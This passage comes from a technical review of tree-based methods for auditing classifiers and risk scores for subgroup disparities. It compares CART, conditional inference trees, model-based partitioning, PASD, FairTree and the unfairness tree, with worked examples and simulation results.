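This could easily spoil the audit of the 1,000 people. Suppose the records also show which of 50 districts each person lives in, with 20 people in each, and the errors are unrelated to district. Some districts will have more errors than others by chance. If CART puts those on one side and the rest on the other, the split will typically have a chi-squared of about 32. That is higher than the 19.6 for sex and age, so CART will usually divide people by district first. It may still find older women further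 down the tree, but in two separate leaves, each with a meaningless list of districts in its rule.

Breiman and colleagues, who introduced CART trees, noted in 1984 that the method favours predictors with many possible cuts. Loh calls an algorithm unbiased if every predictor has the same chance of selection when none is related to the target. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) tested for this bias in 1,000 simulation runs, with 120 cases and five irrelevant predictors, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. CART trees strongly favoured the predictors with many possible cuts, while conditional inference trees showed no such preference.

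In Strobl and colleagues' second simulation, the two-category predictor affected the outcome, which occurred in 40% of cases in one category and 60% in the other. They used forests, which combine many trees grown on random samples of the data. Forests of CART trees correctly identified this predictor in about 40% of runs, and forests of conditional inference trees in about 73%. Audit data often have a similar mix of predictors, because sex usually has two categories while postcode and occupation have many.

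### Conditional inference trees test first and cut second

A conditional inference tree chooses the predictor and the cut in separate steps. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis published the method in 2006 and describe its software in *ctree*. At each node, the program tests whether each predictor is related to the target and selects the one with the smallest p-value. It then looks for a cut on that predictor only.

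The p-value comes from a permutation test. To test sex in the example, imagine dealing out the 150 errors at random among the 1,000 people. This breaks any link between errors and sex but keeps the number of errors and the number of women as they were. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of results that chance can produce. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, calculate the p-value from B shuffles as

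p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Sex and age would almost certainly both reach it, even if one had a somewhat larger gap. Milletich and colleagues break ties between predictors at random.

Hothorn and colleagues don't need to shuffle, because formulas give the mean and variance of women's error count over all possible shuffles. The mean is 75 errors and the standard deviation is about 5.65. Women's actual 100 errors are about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and squaring that figure before rounding gives the same chi-squared of about 19.6.

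This test accounts for the number of categories. When district is irrelevant, the chi-squared over all 50 districts averages about 49, so a value of 49 has a p-value of nearly 0.5. The tree would split on sex or age instead of district.

The program also applies the Bonferroni correction at each node, counting one test for each predictor. With ten predictors, each needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Hothorn and colleagues use a close variant that replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)^m for m predictors. If the smallest p-value among ten predictors is 0.01, it becomes 0.096, which is above 0.05, so the tree does not split that node.

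Milletich and colleagues prove that, if no predictor at a given node is related to the target, the chance of finding any of them significant is at most the chosen significance level, such as 5%. The proof covers one node fixed in advance. A tree tests many nodes and chooses them from the data, so the proof does not limit the tree's overall risk of chance findings.

Too few shuffles can also prevent the tree from splitting. Neher and Wolfson use 500, for which the formula above has a minimum of 1/501, or just under 0.002. If an auditor applied that formula with more than 25 predictors, the adjusted threshold would fall below this minimum, and the tree could never split, however large the disparity. More shuffles take more time, so Milletich and colleagues end a test early once its result looks clear. Without this shortcut, their program took 4.0 to 8.4 times as long, and prediction scores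 changed by at most 0.011. However, their proof applies only to the full test.

After selecting a predictor, the tree splits it at the cut with the largest standardised difference between the two sides. Suppose the auditor has exact ages, with the younger women spread evenly from 20 to 60 and the older women from 60 to 80. The chi-squared would be about 19 for a cut at 50, about 31 for a cut at 60 and about 10 for a cut at 70. The tree would therefore cut at 60, without the auditor having to guess that age.

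However, the standard test in a conditional inference tree can overlook a predictor before the search for a cut begins. For a numeric predictor and a categorical target, the test essentially compares averages (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019, *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning*). In von Zahn and colleagues' simulation of a favoured age band from 42 to 66, people inside and outside the band have the same average age, 54. People with positive and negative outcomes therefore have the same average age, so the test has no difference to detect. CART would find a gap by cutting at 42 or 66. An auditor who prefers a conditional inference tree can group ages into bands before running it.

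### Splitting where a model changes

The trees so far compare averages. Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik (2005), in *Model-based recursive partitioning*, proposed comparing the parameters of a statistical model instead, with otherwise similar steps. The method fits the model to everyone in a node, tests whether its parameters are stable across each predictor, splits on the predictor across which they are least stable, and repeats in each part.

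The test uses each person's contribution to the fit. In the older-women example, the simplest model is a single error rate of 15%. Each error then contributes 0.85 and each correct decision −0.15, so the contributions add up to zero over all 1,000 people. They add up to +25 for women and −25 for men, whereas both sums would be close to zero if one rate fitted both sexes. For a numeric predictor such as age, the program sorts people by value and checks every possible cut for a change, using a p-value that allows for the number of cuts.

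With such a simple model, the result differs little from an ordinary tree. The benefit comes when the model describes a relationship between variables. *Parties, Models, Mobsters* models how the odds of diabetes rise with blood glucose among 768 Pima women. This relationship is least stable across body mass index, so the tree splits on that first. It then splits the women with a higher index by age, which gives three leaves.

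| Rule | Women | Rise in odds per unit of glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index up to 26.3 | 167 | 6.0% |
| Body mass index over 26.3 and age up to 30 | 304 | 4.8% |
| Body mass index over 26.3 and age over 30 | 297 | 2.4% |

An auditor could use a classifier's risk score in place of glucose and look for subgroups in which the same rise in score corresponds to a different rise in actual risk. Suppose the scores of older women are too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top. Their average residual could be zero, so a tree that compares average residuals would miss the problem, but the slope of a model fitted to older women would differ from the slope for other people. Schlosser and colleagues found that, in many of their simulations, the tests were much better at selecting the right predictor when they used contributions for all the model's parameters rather than residuals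 alone.

The model can also include a disparity, such as the gap between men and women, as a parameter. The tree then divides people into subgroups in which that gap differs. *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) adapts the method in this way to compare two classifiers.

### Stopping rules and the subgroups an auditor sees

Without a stopping rule, a tree would keep splitting until each leaf held one person. Conditional inference trees and model-based trees normally stop at a node when no test is significant, but this can stop them too soon. Suppose the auditor had only 200 people, with 50 in each combination of sex and age and the same error rates. At the root, the chi-squared statistic for either sex or age would be 3.92, with a p-value of 0.048. Adjusting for two predictors lowers the threshold to 0.025, so the tree would stop there and report no subgroups,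 even though a direct comparison of older women with everyone else would give a p-value of about 0.0006.

CART grows a large tree first and then prunes it, removing branches that add too little. In one of Zhang and colleagues' versions, the program adds up the strengths of all the splits and subtracts a fixed penalty for each. In the sample of 200, the split by sex has a strength of 3.92, and the split of the women by age has a strength of 6.25. With a penalty of 5, the split by sex would be removed if it were the only split, but the two splits have a combined strength of 10.17, which exceeds their total penalty of 10, so the program keeps both. It chooses the penalty by cross-validation, growing trees on part of the data and checking them on the rest.

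Pruning does not remove CART's bias, because it cuts off a node together with everything below it. A meaningless split by district at the top will survive if there are useful splits below it. *Unbiased recursive partitioning* (Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, 2004) found that conditional inference trees predicted about as well as trees from an exhaustive search but divided the data differently. That difference may not matter much for prediction, but it matters in an audit because the subgroups are the result.

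Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million people, half of them women, error rates of 10.0% for men and 10.2% for women would give a chi-squared of about 11, which easily passes the usual threshold. Zeileis and Hothorn therefore recommend using a much stricter threshold for such data or pruning the tree afterwards. Chouldechova and G'Sell prune splits where the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. In an example with census income data, they merged three leaves whose measured disparities were all within 0.6 percentage points of zero.

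A minimum leaf size prevents the tree from reporting groups too small to measure reliably, but it can also hide a group with a real disparity. If the minimum were 300 in the original example, the tree could not separate the 250 older women, and the auditor would see only that women have twice the error rate of men. The minimum can also change where the tree cuts. Suppose the minimum were 100 and the affected group were 40 women over 80 with an error rate of 30%. The smallest leaf containing them might also include 60 slightly younger women with a rate of 10%, which would lower the leaf's overall rate to 18%. Neher and Wolfson recommend checking how the results change as one excludes increasingly small leaves. Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates in the leaves are also likely to be biased if the auditor measures them on the same people used to choose the cuts.

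A tree's maximum depth limits the number of conditions in a rule. A tree with a depth of one can separate out either women or older people. Separating out older women takes a depth of two, and women aged 42 to 66 take a depth of three, because an age band requires two cuts. Neher and Wolfson allow five levels. Deeper trees can describe narrower groups, but each extra condition leaves fewer people in the leaf.

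## Which kinds of disparity can the published tree methods detect?

Since 2017, researchers have published several methods that audit classifiers and risk scores with a single tree. The four below all grow the tree by recursive partitioning, but each scores possible splits with a different statistic, which limits the disparities it can detect. An auditor who chooses an unsuitable method may get a tree with no splits even when the system has a serious problem.

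### The parameter instability tree

Chouldechova and G'Sell wrote their method for institutions that are thinking of replacing one classifier with another. It looks for subgroups in which the replacement would widen or narrow the gap between two groups, such as women and men. For false positive rates, the quantity of interest is a difference in differences:

Δ = (FPR of women − FPR of men, new classifier) − (FPR of women − FPR of men, old classifier).

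Suppose that in some subgroup the old classifier wrongly labels 20% of women and 15% of men as high risk, and the new one wrongly labels 25% of women and 10% of men. The gap grows from 5 to 15 percentage points, so Δ is 10 points. Δ uses signed gaps, so if the old classifier put women at a 10-point disadvantage and the new one put men at a 10-point disadvantage, Δ would be −20 points even though the gaps are equally large.

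People who get the same label from both classifiers cancel out. Among truly negative people, let p₀₁ be the share that only the new classifier labels positive, and p₁₀ the share that only the old one does. Then

Δ = (p₀₁ − p₁₀ for women) − (p₀₁ − p₁₀ for men).

In the example, p₀₁ and p₁₀ might be 8% and 3% for women, and 2% and 7% for men. That gives (8 − 3) − (2 − 7), or 10 points again.

At each node, the program describes these disagreements with four parameters, one of which is Δ, and fits them to everyone in the node. It then tests whether Δ is stable across each predictor:

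1. Calculate each person's contribution to the estimate of Δ.
2. Add up the contributions within each level of the predictor, such as each age band.
3. Square each sum, divide it by the number of people in that level, and add the results.

If nothing changes across a predictor's K levels, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. The tree splits on the predictor with the smallest p-value and groups its levels to best fit the data. The test is fast because it does not require refitting the model for every predictor. But its p-value assumes that all four parameters are constant, so a change in one of the other three could in principle also cause a split.

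The auditor must name a sensitive attribute with two values and supply the labels from both classifiers. The auditor also needs the true outcomes to compare error rates, but not to compare acceptance rates. The auditor does not need to know how either classifier works or which predictors it uses. For an attribute with more than two values, such as race, Chouldechova and G'Sell suggest comparing the groups in pairs or measuring how much acceptance rates vary among them.

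Naming the attribute lets the tree, like FairTest, find a pure interaction between that attribute and one other predictor. Suppose the new classifier raises the false positive rate for women of race 1 and men of race 2, and lowers it by the same amount for everyone else. The overall gap between women and men may not change, but Δ is positive for one race and negative for the other, so the tree can split by race at the root.

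The test cannot detect a disparity that both classifiers share, because Δ is then zero. An auditor with only one classifier could compare it with a rule that labels everyone negative, which would make Δ the classifier's own gap. This would require changes to the published test, because its formulas divide by p₁₀, which would be zero.

Chouldechova and G'Sell applied the tree to real data but report no simulations, so their paper doesn't show how often the method misses real disparities or produces false ones. The closest evidence comes from Schlosser and colleagues, who tested the same family of methods on linear regressions. They used samples of 250 people and ten candidate predictors, only one of which mattered. The tests did well when the regression changed at the median of that predictor, and worse when it changed at the 90th percentile, which left only a tenth of the people in the smaller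 group. Tests that checked every possible cut, as model-based trees do for numeric predictors, did best with an abrupt change of this kind, while conditional inference tests did better with gradual changes.

The parameter instability tree probably has at least as much trouble with small subgroups. For false positive rates, it can use only the people in a subgroup whose true label is negative, and it has to split them again by the sensitive attribute.

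### PASD compares any measure of performance

Zhang and colleagues audit a single model and don't need a named attribute. Their method, Prediction Accuracy Subgroup Discovery (PASD), calculates a performance measure M on both sides of every possible cut and chooses the cut with the largest value of

s = (M_left − M_right)² / Var(M_left − M_right).

The variance in the denominator keeps the tree from splitting on large differences between tiny groups. If performance is the same on both sides of a cut chosen in advance, s follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so its mean is about 1.

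M can be the average loss or a measure defined only for groups, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one. Suppose a subgroup contains three people who fell ill, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two who stayed well, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The ill person has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The pairs are not independent, because each person appears in several of them, and Zhang and colleagues use a variance formula that accounts for this.

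A subgroup's AUC depends only on how the model ranks people within it. If a model added 0.2 to the score of every older woman, the AUC among older women would stay the same, even though many of them might cross the threshold for "high risk". A tree that splits on AUC would miss this disparity. A subgroup can also have a low AUC because its members have similar risks and are hard to rank, so a low AUC does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the model.

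Zhang and colleagues tested three versions. The simplest fits an ordinary CART tree to people's losses. PASD-1 grows the tree with s, then prunes it to minimise the error in predicting those losses. PASD-2 also grows the tree with s, but prunes it with a fixed penalty for each split, normally 4. It measures each split's strength on people it did not use to grow the tree. Irrelevant splits have an average strength of about 1 on these people, so the penalty removes most such splits. PASD-2 is the only version that works with AUC.

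The simulations used squared error as the measure. Each of the four settings had 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people and six predictors. In the first setting, the model was correct and performed equally well for everyone. In the next two, it was misspecified because it ignored the effect of one predictor and understated the effect of another. These two settings differed only in whether some predictors were correlated. In the last setting, the model was correct, but outcomes were harder to predict for people with one yes-or-no characteristic.

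| Version | No split when no disparity existed | Exact tree, misspecified model | Exact tree, misspecified model and correlated predictors | Exact tree, one hard-to-predict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART on losses | 95.2% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 91.3% |
| PASD-1 | 91.5% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 86.4% |
| PASD-2 | 97.8% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 95.7% |

All three versions are good at finding a single strong split, and PASD-2 rarely reports one that isn't there. The results for the misspecified model look very poor, but they count only exact matches, which are hard to achieve. The simulation's formulas imply an average squared error of 4 for people affected by neither mistake, 5 for people affected by one, and 8 for people affected by both. The exact tree has four leaves, so it must separate the group averaging 4 from a group averaging 5. Individual squared errors have a standard deviation of about 6 in these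 groups, and each group has only about 250 members, so a difference of 1 is easy to miss.

A tree with three leaves would fail the test, but it could still isolate the group with an average of 8, the one an auditor would most want to find. In 44% of runs with uncorrelated predictors, CART on losses produced a three-leaf tree that used exactly the two relevant predictors. PASD-1 did so in 25% of these runs and PASD-2 in 20%. PASD-2 failed more seriously in another 72%, where it used at most one of the two relevant predictors and no others.

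A lighter penalty helps only a little. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 4 to 2, PASD-2 found the exact tree in 8.6% of runs instead of 3.2%, but it also split the data in 12.3% of the runs where no disparity existed, up from 2.2%. An auditor who needs a complete list of subgroups with few chance findings would have to collect more data.

The paper also contains a theorem that all three versions converge on the true performance as the sample grows, if the predictions and outcomes are bounded and the number of leaves grows slowly enough. These conditions are not sufficient as stated, because a tree that never splits satisfies them but returns the same average for everyone, however much data it has. The leaves must also become small, which pruning can prevent. The subgroup simulations do not test PASD-2 with AUC, although the ability to use AUC is its main advantage over CART.

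### FairTree separates bias from variance

Two models can have the same average squared error for older women even if one consistently scores them too high and the other scores some too high and others too low. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) separates these two kinds of error with a technique from psychometrics, where researchers use similar trees to check whether an exam question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

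For each person, let R be the prediction minus the true outcome. To test whether R changes with age, FairTree sorts the n people by age and adds up how far each person's R lies from the overall average R̄. After a share t of the people, the running total is

W_bias(t) = (1 / (σ_R √n)) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄), summed over the first nt people,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of R. The total starts and ends at zero. If average errors are the same at every age, it behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed at zero. Such a path strays more than 1.358 from zero in only 5% of cases, so a larger maximum is evidence of bias at the 5% level. FairTree places the cut where the path is farthest from zero. It applies the Bonferroni correction when it tests several predictors, but needs none for the number of cuts.

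Suppose all the errors in the example of 1,000 people were false positives, so that R is 1 for each error and 0 for each correct decision. If FairTree puts the 500 women first, their deviations add up to 25, because they have 25 more errors than expected. The standard deviation is about 0.357 and √1,000 is about 31.6, so W_bias is 25 / (0.357 × 31.6), or about 2.2, which is well above 1.358.

The second process has the same form but uses the squared residuals:

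W_var(t) = (1 / (σ_V √n)) × Σ (Vᵢ − V̄), summed over the first nt people.

To calculate V, FairTree subtracts an average from a person's R and squares the result. If the first test found a break, FairTree subtracts a separate average on each side of it, so that a shift in the average error is not mistaken for a change in spread. Debelak gives the example of software that grades essays. The software is biased against non-native speakers if it consistently marks them down, but its errors have a high variance if it grades some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. Bias may call for a change in how developers train the model, while high variance often means that they need more or better data about the group.

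This separation is less useful when both predictions and outcomes are yes-or-no values, because their average then largely determines their variance. In the example above, the variance of R is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for women and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for men. W_var would reach about 2.3, so FairTree would report a change in both bias and variance, even though the change in variance follows from the change in bias.

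#### Detection rates and the comparison with SliceLine

Debelak calls this version the fluctuation test and compares it with a permutation test of the average loss. The simulations imitate essay grading on a scale from 1 to 4, with five yes-or-no predictors, one of which shifted the average error in half the sample. The table shows how often each method flagged any predictor when the shift was 0.2 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column gives the rate when there was no shift. SliceLine, also in the table, is another program that searches combinations of categories for groups with a high loss.

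| People | Fluctuation test | Permutation test | Tuned SliceLine | Tuned SliceLine, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| 200 | 42.8% | 6.2% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 33.9% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 3.2% |

Without a shift, the fluctuation test flagged a predictor in 2.0% to 4.6% of runs and the permutation test in 3.2% to 5.4%, so both kept false positives close to or below the intended 5%. The large difference in detection rates probably comes from the choice of target. The permutation test uses squared error, which responds weakly to small shifts. Ignoring the rounding of grades, a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error by only 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.29. The fluctuation test uses signed errors, whose average moves by the full 0.2. This is also a reason not to use squared error in PASD when the auditor is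 looking for a modest bias in one direction.

SliceLine found no disparities in any condition at its default threshold. With a threshold tuned for sensitivity, it flagged nearly as many samples without a disparity as with one, except in the largest samples. But the comparison favours FairTree's fluctuation test, because SliceLine received squared errors and looks for groups with a large effect instead of testing every predictor at a fixed significance level. SliceLine also requires categorical predictors, so Debelak divided continuous ones into quarters.

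FairTree was less successful at identifying the type of disparity than at detecting one. In samples of 500, averaged over three effect sizes, the fluctuation test version correctly labelled 89% of pure bias cases, 83% of pure variance cases and 80% of cases with both. The permutation version, which uses a rule of thumb that compares the sizes of the two differences, correctly labelled only 47% of pure bias cases and 27% of cases with both.

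#### Small minorities and age bands

The fluctuation test's detection rate falls sharply when the affected group is very small. With 500 people and a shift of 0.25, it detected the disparity in 99.9% of runs when the group contained half the sample, 90.8% when it contained 100 people and 31.5% when it contained 50. The formula for W_bias explains why. At the boundary between a minority and everyone else, the path reaches an average height of about

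√n × q(1 − q) × shift / σ_R,

where q is the minority's share of the sample. For 100 of 500 people, this is 22.4 × 0.16 × 0.5, or about 1.8. For 50 people it is about 1.0, which is below 1.358 even before any correction for the number of predictors.

The data contain more evidence than this statistic uses. A direct comparison of those 50 people with the other 450 would show a difference of about 3.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. The fluctuation test is less sensitive to small groups because it applies the same threshold along the whole path, although a random path varies much less near its ends, where small groups lie. Debelak suggests that future work could try other statistics. The test still detects larger disparities. When non-native speakers made up 10% of 500 people and the shift was 0.5, it flagged a predictor in 94% of runs.

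Age bands present a similar difficulty. If a shift affects only the middle third of ages, as in the simulated band from 42 to 66, the path moves away from zero, crosses zero during the band and then returns to it. Its peaks are only 4/9 as high as for a shift of the same size between the younger and older halves of the sample, so detecting the band takes about five times as many people. This still improves on the standard test in a conditional inference tree, which misses such a band entirely.

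#### A correlated predictor

One of Debelak's scenarios tests whether the tree identifies the right predictor. Boys mostly wrote about one topic and girls about another, and the simulated grader marked down one topic regardless of who had chosen it. The fluctuation test flagged a predictor in every run but identified the topic as the cause in only 66%. In the remaining runs, an auditor could have concluded that the grader was biased by sex.

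The way FairTree handles unordered categories may contribute to this error. It uses half the data to rank the categories by their average residual and the other half for the test. Topic had three categories, so its test used half the sample, while the test for sex could use all of it. No choice of split can show what caused the disparity, because sex and topic are related. If girls receive lower grades because of the topics they choose, an auditor may still want to report that.

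### The unfairness tree tests relative calibration

Neher and Wolfson designed their unfairness tree for medical risk scores. It asks whether predicted and actual events fall on the same people. To test age, the program compares two shares at every possible cut z: the share of all deaths that occurred among patients aged up to z, and the share of all predicted deaths that the model assigned to them. The number of predicted deaths is simply the sum of the risk scores. The test statistic is the largest difference between the shares:

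T is the largest absolute difference, over all age cutoffs z, between the share of total Y and the share of total S that come from people aged z or younger: T = max over z of | Σ Y (age ≤ z) / Σ Y (everyone) − Σ S (age ≤ z) / Σ S (everyone) |.

This is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the greatest distance between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 100 patients die and the scores of all patients also add up to 100. If patients aged 70 or under account for 40 of the deaths but 50 of the predicted deaths, the distance at age 70 is 0.10. The p-value comes from a permutation test that keeps each patient's outcome and score together. The method otherwise splits the data in much the same way as a conditional inference tree.

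Because the statistic uses shares, it cannot detect an error that is the same proportion of every patient's score. If every patient's true risk is 10% higher than their score, the two shares remain equal and T is zero. But the tree may split the data when the error is the same number of percentage points for everyone. If the true risk is 5 points above the score, a patient with a score of 5% has twice the predicted risk, while one with a score of 50% has only a tenth more. Neher and Wolfson therefore describe the method as a test of relative miscalibration. An auditor should separately check overall calibration and the absolute errors in each leaf.

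#### The correction for treatment

A good risk score can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose a score correctly gives a patient a 40% risk of dying without treatment. If doctors respond by treating the patient successfully, the score will look too high. If doctors treat one subgroup more often than another, the tree could wrongly flag the benefits of treatment as a fault in the score.

Neher and Wolfson address this by replacing each patient's actual outcome with an estimate of the outcome without treatment. They fit one model that predicts the risk m of an untreated patient and another that predicts the probability π of receiving treatment. In its standard form, the estimate is

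Ŷ⁰ = m + (1 − D)(Y − m) / (1 − π),

where D is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. A treated patient simply gets m. An untreated patient also gets a correction for the first model's mistake, and this correction is larger if few similar patients went untreated. For example, an untreated patient who died despite a predicted risk of 0.3, and who had a 75% chance of treatment, gets 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.25, or 3.1. That is impossible as a probability for one person, but the average over many patients can still be accurate.

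Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because the average is right in large samples if either of the two models is correct. It also assumes that the data include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. That assumption could fail in a hospital if doctors based treatment on something they saw but did not record. Auditors can use the actual outcomes without the correction if nobody acted on the predictions in a way that changed those outcomes.

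The unfairness tree can also compare other measures, such as the true positive rate (1 minus the false negative rate). For that rate, it compares each age group's share of all deaths with its share of the deaths that the model labelled "high risk". However, Neher and Wolfson tested only the calibration version in simulations.

#### Single predictors and their combination

Those simulations used ten predictors, two of which affected the accuracy of the scores. Having the first characteristic raised a person's score by m on the log-odds scale, having the second raised it by m/2, and having both added another m. In the strongest case, m was 0.2, so having both raised the score by 0.5, enough to turn a predicted risk of 20% into about 29%. The following results come from 500 runs per condition, with 1,000 people and moderately correlated predictors.

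| m | Any split | Found a relevant predictor | Found the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.10 | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.20 | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false positive rate of 4.8% is close to the intended 5%. Under strong miscalibration, the tree detected a problem in almost every run but identified the affected combination in fewer than a third. In most of the other runs, the auditor would have seen a disparity by one predictor without learning that people with both characteristics fared much worse. Both detection rates improved in larger samples of up to 100,000 people, but in most settings the tree still found single predictors more often than interactions.

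Neher and Wolfson also raised scores only for people who would have the event without treatment, or only for those who would not. At the same strength and sample size, the tree split the data in 16.6% of runs in the first case and 62.6% in the second. The first change barely affected calibration in the simulation, but it made the scores rank people more accurately in some groups than in others. A tree based on AUC would be a more natural choice for finding that kind of difference.

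### The simulated interactions also affect single predictors

FairTree's reported success rate on interactions is much higher than that of Neher and Wolfson's tree, but the two rates do not show which method is better. In Debelak's interaction scenario, the grader marked down only boys who wrote about one particular topic, by 0.35 points, and FairTree's fluctuation test correctly identified sex and topic in every run of 800 essays. This rate measures whether the method flagged the right predictors, whereas Neher and Wolfson counted separately how often their tree recovered the interaction. The sizes of the disparities also differ.

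Neither scenario contains a pure interaction. The next table assumes groups of equal size and shows the size of the disparity in each group, along with the gaps an auditor would see by examining one predictor at a time. The misspecified model in the PASD simulations produces a similar pattern, although Zhang and colleagues do not describe it as an interaction.

| Simulation | Both, first only, second only, neither | Gap by first alone; by second alone | Interaction contrast |
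|---|---|---|---|
| PASD, average squared error | 8, 5, 5, 4 | 2; 2 | 2 |
| FairTree, points deducted | 0.35, 0, 0, 0 | 0.175; 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Unfairness tree, increase in log-odds | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3; 0.2 | 0.2 |

All three are mixtures, so the tree can split first on a single predictor that shows a gap and then find the rest of the pattern. The simulations do not show whether PASD, FairTree or the unfairness tree would detect a pure interaction like the one in the two-by-two example.

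The choice of method also depends on whether true outcomes are available. PASD, FairTree and the unfairness tree compare predictions with true outcomes, which a bank does not have for applicants it turned down. The parameter instability tree can compare acceptance rates without outcomes, but only between two classifiers. To look for disparities in one classifier's acceptance rates, an auditor can fit an ordinary decision tree to its outputs.

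| Method | Measure | Required inputs | Data types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter instability tree | Change in the gap between two groups' error or acceptance rates | Labels from two classifiers; a named sensitive attribute; true outcomes for error rates | Yes-or-no labels and a two-valued attribute; numeric, ordered or categorical predictors |
| PASD | Any single performance measure, including AUC | One model's predictions; true outcomes | Numeric or yes-or-no outcomes; predictors that a threshold can divide |
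| FairTree | Average and variance of prediction errors | One model's predictions; true outcomes | Numeric predictions and outcomes, including 0 and 1; numeric, ordered or categorical predictors |
| Unfairness tree | Relative calibration, true positive rate or precision | One model's risk scores; true outcomes; treatment records for the correction | Scores from 0 to 1 and yes-or-no outcomes; predictors that a threshold can divide |

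## Can a tree find a disparity that no single predictor shows?

A two-level tree can describe the pure interaction in the two-by-two example exactly by splitting people by race and then splitting each race by gender. A greedy search has difficulty finding this tree because it chooses the first split without considering the second.

### No gain from the first split

The 10,000 simulated people have positive rates of 0.3 in two opposite cells and 0.7 in the other two. Half of them have a positive outcome, so the Gini index at the root is 0.5. Splitting by race produces two groups that also have a rate of 0.5, so the index stays the same and the gain is zero. Splitting each race by gender would then lower the index to 0.42, with a chi-squared of about 800 in each race. But at the root, the gains from race, gender and age differ only by sampling noise, even though age has no effect in this simulation.

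When no single predictor shows the disparity, a conditional inference tree usually stops at the root, because none of its tests is significant. CART can split without a significant result, and it will probably split on age first, because age has the most possible cut points. It may split on race and gender further down, but only within an age group, so its rules will include an age condition that has nothing to do with the disparity.

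Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* that the same problem arises deeper in the tree and with continuous predictors. If two predictors have a pure interaction and are independent of all the others, no cut on either one changes the average outcome, even after the tree has split on other predictors.

Weak single effects from other predictors make such a disparity harder to find, because they give the tree something else to split on. In *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 people with ten predictors. Two predictors affected the outcome only through their interaction, four had small effects of their own, and four were irrelevant. Excluding noise, the outcome had a variance of about 0.27. An ordinary CART tree left about 0.26 of that 0.27 unexplained on new data, so it had learned almost nothing.

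### What exact invisibility requires

A pattern has to meet strict conditions to disappear completely from single-predictor comparisons. Suppose four groups of equal size have the rates p₁₁ (both characteristics), p₁₀ (only the first), p₀₁ (only the second) and p₀₀ (neither). If neither characteristic shows a gap, then

p₁₁ + p₁₀ = p₀₁ + p₀₀ and p₁₁ + p₀₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₀.

Adding the two equations gives p₁₁ = p₀₀, and subtracting them gives p₁₀ = p₀₁. If a classifier approves older women less often than average and neither sex nor age shows a gap, it must therefore approve younger men equally rarely. In a balanced population, a classifier that disadvantages only older women must show a gap by sex, age or both.

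The condition is looser when the groups differ in size. Suppose each characteristic applies to 10% of people, independently of the other, and people with both have a rate 0.40 below the average. Neither characteristic shows a gap on its own if people with exactly one are 0.044 above the average and people with neither are 0.005 below it, so the group with neither still shares the disadvantage, but only slightly. This example is closer than the balanced simulation to von Zahn and colleagues' account of General Motors, in which the hiring of Black men and white women concealed the exclusion of Black women.

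Predictors with more than two levels allow other patterns. *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* uses a genetic model with two genes, each with three possible genotypes. Only three of the nine combinations carry any risk of disease, but if both versions of each gene are equally common, each gene's three genotypes have the same average risk.

All these patterns depend on exact offsets, and nothing in the way people build classifiers would normally produce them.

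### Diluted disparities

A more plausible way for a disparity to hide is dilution. Suppose k yes-or-no predictors each divide people in half, independently of one another. Everyone has a positive rate of p, except the people who meet all k conditions, whose rate is lower by δ. All the affected people fall on one side of any one of these predictors, where they make up 1/2^(k−1) of the group. They lower that side's average accordingly, while the other side stays at p:

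gap by one predictor = δ / 2^(k−1).

The next table uses p = 0.7, δ = 0.4 and 1,000 people, and leaves sampling noise aside.

| Conditions, k | Share of people affected | Gap by one predictor | Chi-squared for that gap | Chi-squared for affected people against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.20 | 42 | 125 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 11 | 77 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.05 | 2.8 | 43 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.025 | 0.7 | 23 |

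With ten predictors, a conditional inference tree needs a chi-squared of about 7.9 to split the root. If the disparity took four conditions to describe, the tree would usually stop there, even though a direct comparison would show the disparity clearly. With 10,000 people, the chi-squared for the gap on a single condition would be about 28, and the tree would split. Each correct split doubles the gap among the remaining people, which makes later splits easier. More data therefore reveal a diluted disparity, but the expected gain from the first split in a pure interaction is zero at any sample size.

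Genetics research shows that the two cases are easily confused. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants, two of which could interact. In their "interaction only" model, disease risk rose only in people who carried both variants. Random forests could often detect the two variants, but variants with effects of their own tended to mask them. Measures designed for pairs rarely showed that the two variants interacted.

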